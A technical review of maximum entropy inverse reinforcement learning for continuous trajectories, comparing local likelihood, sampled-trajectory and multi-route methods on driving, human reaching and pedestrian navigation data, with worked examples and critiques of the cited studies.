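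Xu and colleagues compared the local likelihood with two ways of learning from generated trajectories. One draws trajectories from the current model by Langevin sampling, which follows the gradient of the cost with added noise. The other computes a single low-cost trajectory with iLQR, a solver that repeatedly approximates the problem as linear-quadratic. The table gives the root-mean-square position error in metres.

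| Method | Massachusetts, 1 s ahead | Massachusetts, 3 s ahead | NGSIM, 1 s ahead | NGSIM, 4 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.340 | 1.023 | 0.569 | 4.919 |
| Local likelihood | 0.386 | 0.987 | 0.503 | 4.530 |
| One optimised trajectory | 0.307 | 0.786 | 0.351 | 1.874 |
| Langevin sampling (average) | 0.255 | 0.637 | 0.311 | 1.860 |

On NGSIM, predictions from the local likelihood were only 8% better four seconds ahead than assuming that every car keeps its speed and doesn't steer. On the Massachusetts highway, they were worse than that assumption one second ahead. The method's main advantage was that it trained faster, taking about one minute per pass through the Massachusetts data, compared with three for Langevin sampling.

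Xu and colleagues blame the Laplace approximation, which they consider too inaccurate for complex costs. The comparison with the single optimised trajectory supports part of this explanation. Both methods used iLQR, so the difference probably comes from the learned weights rather than the solver used for prediction.

But the experiment doesn't isolate the approximation as the cause. The distance to the nearest obstacle has a kink wherever a different car becomes the nearest, and a local expansion can't represent kinks. NGSIM also contains no steering or acceleration commands, so Xu and colleagues inferred them by fitting a simple vehicle model, which left an average position error of 0.97 metres. Methods that generate trajectories also adjust the weights until the features of those trajectories resemble those of the recordings. The local method uses only the slopes and curvatures of the cost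 along the recordings, so it can fit them well even if its lowest-cost path drifts away from them after a few seconds.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, also predicted real traffic at roundabouts more accurately with sampled trajectories than with the local likelihood. They object that everyday drivers don't provide the nearly optimal demonstrations that the local method needs, and that gradients and inverse Hessians take a long time to compute for long trajectories. The linear-time algorithms largely answer the objection about speed, but the one about drivers is harder to answer because a driver who hesitates while merging may be far from any local minimum of the cost.

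### More recent uses

The 2025 review *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* credits Levine and Koltun with bringing maximum entropy learning to continuous driving behaviour. Recent methods tend to estimate Z differently. *HAD-Gen* (2025), which learns driving styles for simulated traffic, calls Z intractable in continuous, high-dimensional spaces and approximates it with a limited number of generated trajectories. In robotics and motor control, Mehrdad and colleagues obtain their comparison trajectories by solving optimal control problems. Estimating Z from generated trajectories requires neither second derivatives of the features nor a positive definite Hessian.

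The local expansion is still useful for planning with a known cost. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, use it to plan the motion of several robots or cars that must avoid one another. At each iteration, they replace the distribution over an agent's next control with a Gaussian centred on the currently planned control, and they assume that the curvature is positive. Levine and Koltun's formula would instead centre the Gaussian at u − H⁻¹g. Centring it on the planned control avoids an optimisation step but ignores any slope that remains there. To learn the cost weights, they use 30 sampled trajectories per demonstration instead of the local likelihood.

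## Comparing demonstrations with sampled nearby trajectories

A simple way to generate comparison trajectories is to distort each demonstration at random. The method then computes the features of the distorted copies and searches for weights that give the demonstration a lower cost than the copies. It was developed from path integral control, a theory of optimal control for systems with noisy controls.

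### Matching noise to control cost

When the dynamics are random, the plain density exp(−c)/Z usually treats a lucky outcome as something the demonstrator could have chosen. Path integral control covers a special case in which the plain density is nevertheless correct. Theodorou, Buchli and Schaal (2010), in *A Generalized Path Integral Control Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, consider systems of the form

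ẋ = f(x) + G(x)(u + ε),

where f describes the motion without control, G determines how the controls act on the state, and ε is Gaussian noise with covariance Σ. The noise enters through the controls, like a tremor in a muscle's force. The demonstrator minimises the expected value of a state cost, which can have any form, plus ½uᵀRu per unit of time. The theory also requires a positive number λ such that

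λR⁻¹ = Σ.

To see what this condition does, suppose nobody controls the system. Over a short time Δt, the log-probability of a random push ε is −½εᵀΣ⁻¹ε Δt plus a constant. Under the condition, Σ⁻¹ = R/λ, so this equals −½εᵀRε Δt / λ. That is minus the cost of making the same push deliberately, divided by λ. Every lucky push therefore has a price that matches its improbability, and optimal behaviour has the trajectory density

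p(τ) = exp(−S(τ)/λ) / Z,

where S is the state cost plus the control cost of the total push u + ε. In the notation used so far, c = S/λ.

If G depends on the state, Theodorou and colleagues add a correction to S. For an arm controlled by torques, G contains the inverse of the mass matrix M, and the correction adds −Σ log det M to c. The same term converts a density over torques into a density over velocities.

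The scatter now has a different explanation, in which the demonstrator is perfectly optimal and all the variation comes from noise. *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (Kappen, 2008) gives the example of a spider that can walk home over a narrow bridge or around a lake. A sober spider takes the bridge because that route is shorter, but a drunk one walks around the lake because it might fall off the bridge. Someone who watched the drunk spider but assumed it was sober would wrongly infer that it dislikes bridges.

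The condition requires a smaller penalty on control where noise is larger. If torque noise has four times the variance at the shoulder that it has at the elbow, a given torque must be penalized four times as heavily at the elbow. Kappen points out that the condition allows no control in a direction without noise. Some λ always satisfies the condition when there is one control and one state variable, but the condition is restrictive when there are several controls. *The response field approach to path integral control* (Stamatescu, 2026) requires the same λ to work in every state and at every moment.

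Theodorou and colleagues defend the condition by arguing that a system needs strong control where disturbances are large. But needing strong control doesn't make its control cost low. An electric motor can be precise and also have a low control cost, which the condition rules out if another motor on the same robot is noisier and has a higher control cost.

The condition also confines noise to the parts of the state that the controls drive directly. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (2015) calls this "not too restrictive" because many systems satisfy it. A seated person's arm roughly does, since muscles act on every joint, but a runner bumped at the hip does not, because no muscle pushes the pelvis directly against the world. Even the arm violates the theory's requirement that Σ not depend on u, because human motor noise grows with the command.

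The condition also restricts which costs one can fit. The control term in c is ½uᵀΣ⁻¹u, so measuring the torque noise would already determine the weights on the controls. If the fitted weights are equal for two joints whose noise differs by a factor of four, the path integral interpretation can't be right. One can still use the algorithm without that interpretation, as Mainprice and colleagues do by treating the motion as deterministic. The samples then approximate the same Z as in the previous sections, and scatter in the demonstrations again reflects the demonstrator's inconsistency.

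### Replacing Z with a sum

The inverse algorithm has four steps and an optional fifth:

1. Perturb each demonstration at random to obtain a set of nearby trajectories.
2. Compute the feature vector fₛ of each sample and f_d of the demonstration.
3. Replace Z with the sum of exp(−θ·f) over the samples and the demonstration.
4. Find the weights that make the demonstrations most probable.
5. Compute the lowest-cost trajectory under these weights, add it to the set, and return to step 3.

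For one demonstration, the log-likelihood is

L(θ) = −log[1 + Σₛ exp(−θ·(fₛ − f_d))].

This is a softmax, in which each trajectory's probability is its exp(−cost) divided by the total for the set. The gradient is again the expected features minus the demonstrated ones, with the expectation now over the set. L is concave in the weights for any fixed set of samples, so the optimisation in step 4 is easy, and the hard part is choosing the samples.

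Suppose there is one feature, which equals 1.0 for the demonstration and 1.5 and 2.0 for two samples. The demonstration's probability is 1/(1 + exp(−0.5θ) + exp(−θ)). It is 0.33 at θ = 0, 0.67 at θ = 2 and 0.99 at θ = 10, and it keeps rising, so the weight grows without limit. If we add a sample at 0.8, the gradient vanishes where

0.2 exp(0.2θ) = 0.5 exp(−0.5θ) + exp(−θ),

which gives θ ≈ 2.1. The demonstration's probability is then only 0.33, and the sample at 0.8 has a probability of 0.51. The table shows how the answer changes with other samples.

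| Samples | Fitted weight |
|---|---|
| 1.5, 2.0 | No finite maximum |
| 1.5, 2.0, 0.9 | 3.2 |
| 1.5, 2.0, 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 1.5, 2.0, 0.5 | 0.84 |
| 1.5, 2.0, and 0.8 twice | 1.3 |
| 1.5, 0.8, and 2.0 eleven times | 3.5 |

The demonstration is the same in every row. Whether the weight is finite depends on a single sample with a lower cost than the demonstration, and moving that sample from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the weight by almost three quarters. Duplicates also change the weight, because the sum counts each copy as more volume. With eight copies of the 0.8 sample, the best weight is negative. The optimiser in step 5 may return nearly the same trajectory several times, so one should remove near-duplicates.

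With several features, L has no finite maximum if some weighting gives every sample a higher cost than its demonstration. A linear program can check for such a weighting before the fit. Step 5 often fixes this problem, because the optimum under the current weights has a cost no higher than the demonstration's.

An L2 penalty (β/2)θ² also keeps the weights finite, but it then determines their size, as it does with the local likelihood. With the samples at 1.5 and 2.0, the fitted weight is 2.1 for β = 0.1 and 4.8 for β = 0.01. The weight of 2.1 happens to equal the one from the set that includes 0.8, but here it only reflects the choice of β.

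### How far to perturb

Large perturbations rarely produce a trajectory with lower cost than the demonstration. Suppose a movement has 200 control values, the cost is the sum of their squared deviations from the best values, and the demonstrator's deviations have standard deviation t. If the perturbations also have standard deviation t, the chance that a sample has lower cost than the demonstration is around one in a trillion. If their standard deviation is t/10, the chance is about one in four. With a few dozen large perturbations, even a mediocre demonstration therefore looks optimal, and the weights diverge.

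Small perturbations cause a different error. Samples drawn around the demonstration crowd that region, so a plain sum over them does not estimate the integral Z. With one control, the cost θu² and a large number of samples, the error has a closed form. If r is the variance of the demonstrations divided by the variance of the perturbations, then

fitted weight / true weight = ½(1 − 2r + √(1 + 4r²)).

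The ratio is 0.90 when the perturbations' standard deviation is three times the demonstrator's, 0.62 when the two are equal, and close to 0.5 when the perturbations are very small. Importance sampling removes this bias by dividing each sample's term by the probability density with which that sample was drawn. In many dimensions, a few samples may then dominate the sum, and some later methods adapt the sampling distribution to the learned cost.

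The shape of the perturbations also matters. If we shift each point of a path independently by about 1 mm at 100 samples per second, the accelerations change by about 24 m/s², more than twice gravity. A smooth sideways detour of 10 cm that lasts a second needs only 2 m/s². Samples with independent jitter would all score very poorly on acceleration, and we would learn little from them about the other features.

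According to Mainprice and colleagues, the 2013 algorithm of Kalakrishnan and colleagues draws perturbations from a Gaussian with covariance proportional to (KᵀK)⁻¹, where K computes accelerations from positions, so smooth perturbations are the most likely. The matrix printed as K in the paper by Mainprice and colleagues has the pattern 1, −4, 6, −4, 1, which is already the pattern of KᵀK. Multiplying that matrix by its transpose would penalise fourth differences instead of accelerations.

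Finally, a feature has no effect on the likelihood if it has the same value for the demonstration and all its samples. If every sample ends in the recorded posture, the fit doesn't show how much the person cares about the final posture.

### Early tests on a point mass and a robot arm

Aghasadeghi and Bretl used all five steps in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals* (2011). They simulated a point mass moving across a plane from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The state cost combined six features, each a sum of many Gaussian bumps with random positions and shapes. They gave the algorithm one optimal demonstration and 50 samples. They made the samples by adding noise to the parameters of a movement that reproduced the demonstration.

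They fitted the weights with iterative scaling, which adds to each weight the logarithm of the expected feature divided by the demonstrated one. In the example with samples at 0.8, 1.5 and 2.0, the expected feature is 1.325 at θ = 0, so the first update adds ln 1.325 = 0.28. After each fit, they added the current optimum to the set.

The true cost of the best candidate trajectory approached that of the demonstration over the iterations. This supports adding optima, but the test was easy because the algorithm was given the weights on control, final position and final velocity, and the six features could represent the true cost exactly. Aghasadeghi and Bretl call the results preliminary and did not compare their method with others. Their S omits the determinant correction, which makes no difference for a point mass but would for an arm.

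In 2013, Kalakrishnan and colleagues learned cost functions for robot manipulation by comparing demonstrations with sampled nearby trajectories. Their L1 penalty keeps the problem convex, and they proposed an efficient algorithm for minimising the penalised objective. They learned one cost for redundancy resolution, choosing among the many joint configurations that put the hand in the same place. They learned another over whole trajectories and used it to plan grasping and manipulation. They report that the method outperformed earlier algorithms in high-dimensional problems. The demonstrations need only be locally optimal, because all the samples lie near them.

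### Predicting a co-worker's reach

Mainprice and colleagues adapted this algorithm to the pairs of people placing coloured balls on pegs. In this task, a person's hand has to reach a certain point, but the person can finish in many postures. The researchers therefore let the final posture vary in the samples, then corrected each sample so that the hand ended at the goal. Each correction spreads a small adjustment over the whole trajectory in the way that adds the least acceleration. Sampling different final postures makes it possible to learn weights for the final posture.

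Sampled trajectories that collided with something were discarded, so the fit had no examples of the collisions with the table that the person avoids, and the weight on obstacles was set by hand.

People also adjust to their partner during a reach. Mainprice and colleagues therefore cut each recorded reach into shorter ones, with a new one starting every 0.1 seconds and using the partner's position at that moment. This turned seven reaches into 33 demonstrations, and a larger set of 73 into 461. To predict a reach, they could plan once from the start or replan repeatedly as the partner moved.

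The learned weights were compared with two costs set by hand. One contained only squared acceleration, and the other also contained distances between the two people. The table shows the mismatch between reaches predicted without replanning and the recorded reaches, after stretching time to align them. Lower values mean better predictions.

| Test | Measure | Learned weights | Acceleration only | Acceleration and distances |
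|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 reaches, each left out in turn | Hand | 17.8 | 18.3 | 20.4 |
| 7 reaches, each left out in turn | Joint centres | 61.3 | 69.7 | 76.1 |
| 20 test reaches from 3 pairs | Hand | 9.7 | 10.5 | 12.8 |
| 20 test reaches from 3 pairs | Joint centres | 46.0 | 43.0 | 50.7 |

The learned weights predicted the hand slightly better, but on the larger test, plain acceleration predicted the rest of the body better. The manually set costs lacked the posture features, so some of the improvement may come from those features rather than from learning their weights.

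Replanning made little difference on most reaches. In one reach, however, the single plan went through the partner's arm, so replanning lowered the mismatch from 52.8 to 44.9 for the hand and from 49.2 to 36.2 for the joint centres.

Fifteen people also did the same task while a PR2 robot moved through the workspace, which gave 2,120 reaches. In every run, the weights learned from human pairs predicted these reaches better than either cost set by hand. Predictions also improved between the first run and the seventh. Mainprice and colleagues attribute this to people hesitating less as they got used to the robot, since a planner that always heads for the goal can't predict a pause.

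The comparison with a statistical model is less fair, because the planner was given the hand's final position and the statistical model had to predict it. The statistical model, which recognised the type of reach from its first 30%, had a hand mismatch of 21.8, far worse than the planner's 9.7. A robot that has to yield early would also have to predict the final position.

### Minimal Observation IRL

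Mehrdad and colleagues argue that samples close to the demonstration don't show enough of what a person avoids. Their algorithm, Minimal Observation IRL, replaces random perturbations with solutions to optimal control problems. It starts with small positive weights, solves for the best trajectory, and uses that trajectory as the first comparison. In a scene with obstacles, this trajectory may go straight through them, which provides information that small distortions of a safe path can't.

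At each iteration, the algorithm looks for a change Δθ to the current weights θ by minimising

log[1 + Σᵢ γᵢ exp(−Δθ·(fᵢ − f_d))], with γᵢ = exp(−θ·(fᵢ − f_d)),

plus penalties on Δθ. The factor γᵢ scales each comparison trajectory by how plausible it is under the current weights. At θ = 2 in the earlier example, the samples at 0.8, 1.5 and 2.0 get factors of 1.49, 0.37 and 0.14. Mehrdad and colleagues present this scaling as a way to tune the influence of each trajectory. But the two exponentials multiply to exp(−(θ + Δθ)·(fᵢ − f_d)), so the expression is the ordinary softmax likelihood at the new weights. The scaling does not change the objective.

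To decide whether to accept a step, the algorithm solves for the best trajectory under the proposed weights. It keeps the step only if that trajectory is closer to the demonstration in cost or in features. Otherwise it cuts the step to a quarter of its size and tries again, up to ten times. The softmax therefore gives only the direction of the step, while its size depends on the comparison with an optimal trajectory. This makes the algorithm similar to the classical nested method, although it solves far fewer control problems.

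In the simulations, the algorithm kept only the latest trajectory for comparison. In the robot arm test, the likelihood therefore contained a single exponential and had no finite maximum unless the demonstration and that trajectory had identical features. Mehrdad and colleagues kept every weight between 0 and 1 in that test. In the point mass tests, they also compared the remainders of the two trajectories from 19 later starting times, so the objective sums 20 terms and can have a finite maximum. In both cases, the size of the fitted weights also depends on the starting values and the accepted steps, so it doesn't measure how consistent the demonstrator is.

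Mehrdad and colleagues tested the algorithm against the 2011 method and a 2010 forerunner of Kalakrishnan and colleagues' method. In three scenes where a point mass had to avoid obstacles, trajectories planned with the algorithm's learned costs had true costs 1% to 19% above the optimum. The 2011 method's trajectories came within 2% and 16% of the optimum in two scenes but never reached the target in the third. The 2010 method's trajectories had over three times the optimal cost in one scene and missed the target in the other two.

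The robot arm experiment used 37 features and a simulated seven-joint Kuka arm reaching past four boxes. The new algorithm needed 14 trajectories, and its solution had a cost function value 14% above the optimum. The 2011 method needed 55 trajectories, and its solution was 18% above the optimum. With the 2010 method, the arm stood almost still.

The 2010 method had only 20 local samples for 37 weights, so its failure is weak evidence of how it would perform with a few hundred. Every demonstration also came from a solver with known weights, whereas human demonstrations are noisier. After Mehrdad and colleagues moved the boxes and the goal, the new algorithm's solution had twice the optimal cost under the true cost function. However, it avoided the boxes while the supposedly optimal trajectory hit them, so the true cost function, which they had tuned for the original scene, was poorly suited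 to the new one.

### Human reaches with weights that change over time

In two further studies, Mehrdad and colleagues applied the algorithm to the recorded reaches towards the vertical bar. The cost combines the seven features below, where v and a are the joint velocities and accelerations, V is the hand velocity, u is the torques, u̇ is their rate of change and M is the mass matrix.

| Feature | Formula |
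|---|---|
| Hand velocity | Σ V·V Δt |
| Joint velocity | Σ v·v Δt |
| Joint acceleration | Σ a·a Δt |
| Torque | Σ u·u Δt |
| Torque change | Σ u̇·u̇ Δt |
| Geodesic | Σ vᵀMv Δt |
| Energy | Σ \|v·u\| Δt |

The geodesic feature is twice the kinetic energy, summed over time. The energy feature adds up the work at the joints before taking the absolute value, so work done at the shoulder can cancel work absorbed at the elbow. That might be one reason the energy feature received little weight.

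In these studies, the algorithm accepts a step if it brings the predicted joint angles and velocities closer to the recorded ones. It also divides the movement into equal time windows, each with its own seven weights.

In their 2025 study, Mehrdad and colleagues used reaches by two people. For each of the five starting postures, they fitted the weights to ten reaches by one person, then predicted that person's other ten reaches and twenty by the second person. The table gives the average joint-angle error in degrees.

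| Time windows | Reaches used in the fit | Same person, other reaches | Another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 11.5 |
| 6 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

Weights that change between windows clearly improve predictions, even on reaches not used in the fit. This is the best evidence for them, because the rows differ only in the number of windows. Going from six windows to eight improved predictions for the first person but not for the second, which may be a sign of overfitting. An error of 8 degrees is not negligible, since at the shoulder it moves a fingertip 60 cm away by about 8 cm, unless an error at the elbow compensates.

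In 2026, Mehrdad and colleagues tested whether a single cost function could describe the reaches of 15 people. They fitted a separate cost function for each person and posture, then one per person, and finally one for all 15. The baseline was the set of fixed weights that Berret and colleagues had obtained for the same data with a nested method. The table below gives the errors in degrees, with averages over the five postures in the last row.

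| Posture | Per person and posture | Per person | Same for everyone | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 7.8 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 12.1 | 17.4 | 18.0 | 20.2 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 | 14.6 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 13.6 | 14.8 | 15.5 |
| Average | 9.7 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 15.7 |

Mehrdad and colleagues report that the single cost reduced the average error by 27% compared with the baseline. This figure is calculated from an overall error of 11.17 degrees, which seems to be a copying mistake. The same overall values appear for the per-person costs and the single cost, and they exactly match the most specific fit's results for posture 5. Averaging the errors for the five postures instead gives 12.5 degrees, a reduction of about 20%.

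A single cost did as well on average as a separate cost for each person, which supports the idea that people reach in similar ways. The comparison with the baseline is weaker evidence for weights that change, because the new costs have many more weights than the baseline and were fitted with a different method.

The weight on joint acceleration was high at the start and end of the reach and lower in the middle, where the weight on torque change rose. Mehrdad and colleagues suggest that people avoid abrupt commands at the start, stabilise the hand at the end, and limit changes in torque in between to keep the joints coordinated. The dip in the acceleration weight could also be partly an artefact. Joint accelerations pass through zero near the middle of a reach, so the acceleration feature is small there for both the recorded and the predicted movement. This makes the gradient for its weight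 small, so the weight may stay near its low starting value.

The single cost was fitted to 75 of about 1,500 reaches, so most of the reaches it predicted were not used in the fit. But all 15 people contributed to the fit, and the only test on an unseen person is in the 2025 study, with a single participant. Leaving out each of the 15 people in turn would better test whether the cost applies to people in general.

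## Handling several distinct routes to the goal

The least computationally demanding way to estimate the expected features is to solve for the lowest-cost trajectory under the current weights and use its features. Kuderer (2015) learned highway driving styles this way in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation*, and Xu and colleagues did much the same in the version of their method that computes a single optimised trajectory. With a gradient-based solver, this approach needs no samples or Hessian. But it ignores the scatter around the best trajectory, and it can't represent people who take different routes.

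### What the most likely trajectory leaves out

Suppose the most likely value of a control u is 0 and its variance is 0.25. The expected value of the feature u² is 0.25, but the shortcut of evaluating the feature at the most likely value gives 0. If the most likely value is 2, the expectation is 4.25 and the shortcut gives 4, an error of about 6%. The shortcut is therefore acceptable when the distribution is peaked sharply enough that its spread adds little to the feature values of the most likely trajectory.

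For a Gaussian distribution, the missing parts of the features, each multiplied by its weight, add up to an excess cost of half a unit for each of the d control values. This error also prevents the fit from settling, because the best trajectory never costs more than the demonstration, and costs the same only if the demonstration is itself optimal. With noisy demonstrations, the predicted features therefore can't match the demonstrated ones at any non-zero weights, and following the gradient in small steps steadily shrinks all the weights towards zero, which is a useless solution. Anyone who uses the shortcut should fix the overall scale of the weights and not treat it as a measure of the demonstrator's consistency.

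Kuderer acknowledges that the shortcut treats drivers as minimising a cost rather than drawing from a distribution. He chose it because sampling required a lot of computation, and found it suitable for highway driving. It probably helped that he described each car's path by a spline, a smooth curve with few free parameters, which keeps d small. It probably also helped that he gave the optimiser the lane the driver had ended up in, which removed the need to predict the choice of lane.

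### Why one peak is not enough

If 60% of people pass a pillar on the left and 40% on the right, the model should predict an average of 0.6 for a feature that equals 1 on the left and 0 on the right. The shortcut predicts 1 or 0, depending on which side is optimal under the current weight. Each gradient step therefore pushes the weight back towards the point where the sides tie, and the prediction jumps between 1 and 0. The single-peak expansion around each demonstration avoids these jumps, but it can't learn the preference because this feature has no slope or curvature along any path.

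One remedy is to include the best trajectory of every route. *Feature-Based Prediction of Trajectories for Socially Compliant Navigation* (Kuderer, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2012) does this for pedestrians by approximating the distribution over trajectories with spikes of probability at its peaks. This allows several routes but leaves out the variation among trajectories within each one.

The missing scatter then distorts the choice of route. Suppose a single feature with a true weight of 1 equals 1 on the best path of a short route and 4 on the best path of a long one, and each route has two control values and the same curvature. In the exact model, 5% of people take the long route. Scatter within the routes adds 1 to the feature's average, bringing it to 2.14. A model made of spikes has no scatter, so it can match that average only if 38% of people take the long route, which gives a fitted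 weight of 0.16.

In *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues report the same fault in the 2012 method, which underestimated the features and therefore favoured very unlikely routes.

### Labelling the routes

Two trajectories with the same start and end belong to the same homotopy class if one can bend into the other without crossing an obstacle. Testing this directly is difficult, so Kretzschmar, Kuderer and their colleagues at the University of Freiburg label trajectories by their winding angles. To compute the angle for an obstacle, they take the direction from any point inside it to the walker at each time step and add up the changes.

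Someone who walks from the west side of a pillar to the east side moves through −180 degrees around the pillar by the northern route and +180 degrees by the southern route. The first and last directions from the pillar are the same for both routes, so the changes in angle must be added up along the whole path, in steps small enough to show which way the walker is turning.

For two people, the relevant direction points from the first to the second. If they swap places, this direction turns through +180 degrees when each keeps to the right and −180 degrees when each keeps to the left. A joint trajectory of several people has one angle for each person-obstacle pair and one for each pair of people.

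Kuderer shows that these angles do not fully describe the homotopy class, although Kretzschmar and colleagues write that they do. The angles record how far a path winds around each obstacle but not in what order. Two paths can wind around two obstacles in different orders and have identical angles, even though neither can be deformed into the other without crossing an obstacle. People rarely walk such loops, so the angles work well as labels in most practical situations.

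Homotopy classes are less useful in three dimensions. A hand can pass a mug on the left, on the right or over the top, but these paths all belong to the same class because each can be continuously deformed into the others without touching the mug. They may still be separate local minima of the cost, which is all the next approximation requires.

### One Gaussian per route

Suppose an optimiser has found the best trajectory on each route k, with cost cₖ and Hessian Hₖ. The gradient is zero there, so the Gaussian integral from the local likelihood has no slope term, and adding up the routes gives

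Z ≈ (2π)^(d/2) Σₖ exp(−cₖ) |Hₖ|^(−1/2).

The probability of route k is its share of this sum, so it is proportional to exp(−cₖ)|Hₖ|^(−1/2). The expected features are the mean features within each Gaussian, averaged over the routes using these probabilities as weights.

If two routes cost 3 and 4 and have equal determinants, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. If the second route's determinant is four times smaller, its weight doubles and the probabilities become 0.58 and 0.42. A smaller determinant means that more trajectories near the route cost only slightly more than the best one there.

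Weighting routes by cost alone would give 0.73 and 0.27 in both cases. This weighting treats each route as one option, as on a road network, whereas under the maximum entropy density over trajectories, a route's weight includes all the trajectories around it. The difference can be large when there are many controls. If one route has 2% less curvature than another in each of 100 directions, its weight increases by a factor of 2.7, which offsets one unit of cost.

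Multiplying all the weights by ten multiplies the cost differences between routes by ten but leaves the ratio of the determinants unchanged. Cost alone is therefore a good approximation for a very consistent demonstrator, but for a noisy one the width of each route also matters, as do the coordinates used to measure it.

Wang and Theodorou (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Differential Dynamic Programming*, derived a mixture of this kind for planning with a known cost. Their method makes a quadratic expansion around each of several trajectories and weights the resulting Gaussian policies by cost and curvature. The curvature term in their algorithm listing is the one to use when adapting the code for inverse problems, because the corresponding equation in the text lacks a factor of the temperature α and is correct only when α = 1.

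They used the mixture to help an optimiser escape poor routes. On a point mass in a maze-like scene, the average final cost was 32.25 for the ordinary optimiser, 10.76 with one Gaussian and 1.76 with several. For a robot arm among obstacles, the costs were 22.84, 20.28 and 12.56, in the same order. On a simulated car, running eight routes in parallel took 2.8 milliseconds, compared with 1.5 for the ordinary optimiser. Solving for several routes each time the weights change is therefore fast enough to be practical for small systems, although these tests did not involve learning a cost.

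The approximation requires the optimiser to reach the bottom of each valley. If it stops at a cost half a unit above the minimum, the route's weight is about 40% too low. Subtracting the slope term ½gᵀH⁻¹g from the cost largely corrects this. A similar problem is that a route with a high cost early on may end up with the lowest. To allow for this, So and colleagues let each route improve for eight iterations before replacing any.

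As with sampled trajectories, duplicates distort the sum. If the optimiser finds the route with cost 3 twice and the one with cost 4 once, counting all three solutions raises the lower-cost route's probability from 0.73 to 0.84. This can easily happen because, as *Second-Order Stein Variational Dynamic Optimization* (2024) notes, the trajectories in such a mixture may collapse onto a few routes during optimisation. For routes in a plane, winding angles can identify the duplicates.

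Researchers still use this kind of mixture mainly for planning. *Generalized Maximum Entropy Differential Dynamic Programming* (2024) reviews the 2021 version, and *Pareto-Optimal Entropy-Regularized Trajectory Optimization* (2026) weights each valley by its local partition factor.

### The Freiburg model of pedestrians

Kretzschmar and colleagues learn the choice of route separately from the motion along it. Their model covers the joint trajectory of everyone in a scene, because each person's path depends on where the others go. Each path is a cubic spline defined by positions and velocities at a few control points.

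The continuous layer describes motion within a homotopy class. It has five features:

- travel time
- squared acceleration, summed over time
- squared velocity, summed over time
- the inverse squared distance to other people, summed over time
- the inverse squared distance to the nearest obstacle, summed over time

In Kuderer's version, travel time is itself a free parameter of the spline. The fit can therefore learn how much people care about time.

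The discrete layer gives each class ψ a probability proportional to exp(−Θ·g(ψ)), where g contains features of the class and Θ their weights. One feature adds up the winding angles between people, so the model can learn a custom of keeping right. Another counts how often someone walks through a group, passing two of its members on opposite sides. A third is the cost of the best trajectory in the class.

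The third feature distinguishes the Freiburg model from the mixture of Gaussians. The mixture fixes the weight on route cost at 1 and also accounts for the width of the cost valley around each route, while the Freiburg model learns the weight and does not use the width. If two routes cost 3 and 4 and there are no other features, a learned weight of 0.5 gives them probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38, and a weight of 2 gives 0.88 and 0.12. The model can therefore describe people who walk very smoothly but are careless about which side they take, or the reverse.

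Learning has two stages. The first fits the continuous weights, which are the same for all classes, by comparing each demonstration only with other trajectories in its own class. The second holds those weights fixed and fits Θ to the classes people chose.

Kretzschmar and colleagues use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for the first stage. The algorithm treats a trajectory as a ball rolling over the cost surface, gives the ball a random push, and follows its motion using the gradient of the cost. It accepts or rejects the end point so that, in the long run, trajectories appear in proportion to their density. Close encounters have a very high cost, so a single run would almost never cross from one class to another. The method starts a separate run in each class from that class's best trajectory. Kuderer's version also rejects any sample that leaves the class.

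The model assumes that everyone minimises a shared cost. Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2020), in *Diversity in Action*, object that this amounts to one brain controlling all the pedestrians. Kretzschmar and colleagues accept that the assumption would fail in an evacuation but consider it reasonable in an office.

### Tests on pedestrians and a wheelchair

Kretzschmar and colleagues tested the model on two datasets. For the first, they recorded 81 joint trajectories of four people over an hour in an area of about 11 by 8 metres. The participants had to memorise newspaper articles posted at numbered places and all walk to the next place at a signal, so they often needed to avoid one another while thinking about something else. The second dataset contains 71 joint trajectories of three to five people each, recorded over 12 minutes at a hotel entrance.

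They split each dataset into five parts and tested the model on each part after fitting it to the other four. They compared it with the 2012 model, with reciprocal velocity obstacles, which is a collision-avoidance rule, and with the social forces model, in which goals attract people while obstacles and other people repel them. Kuderer and colleagues had already reported that the 2012 model outperformed social forces.

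The new model predicted positions up to four seconds ahead more accurately than all three. It also matched the recorded features better, but that comparison favours it because the two collision-avoidance models don't optimise feature matching directly. All the methods received each person's final position, so the test doesn't show how well they would predict movement when the destination is unknown.

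Ten people then judged whether animated trajectories came from humans or from a computer. Each saw 40 animations, drawn equally from four sources.

| Source of the trajectories | Judged human |
|---|---|
| Recorded people | 79% |
| New model | 68% |
| 2012 model | 40% |
| Social forces | 35% |

The new model's advantage over the other two is statistically significant. This suggests that sampling matters, since the main change from the 2012 model was replacing the spikes with samples. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so the gap between 68% and 79% could be partly due to chance. Whether a model's output looks human is also a weaker test than whether its weights are right.

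The Freiburg group's robot picks the most likely class rather than sampling, follows the best trajectory in it, and replans five times a second. In a simulated hallway with two recorded pedestrians, it kept at least 0.34 metres away from them, averaged 0.56 metres per second, and never had to stop. A conventional planner that assumed constant walking speeds came as close as 0.16 metres with a small safety margin. With a large margin, it kept 0.38 metres away but had to stop in 60% of the time steps.

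The recordings somewhat favoured the learned model because the two pedestrians had been stepping aside for a third person, so they also made room for the simulated robot, whatever it did. The tests with a real robotic wheelchair don't have this problem. In one, a pedestrian insisted on passing an obstacle on the side the robot had planned to use, so the robot updated its prediction and took the other side.

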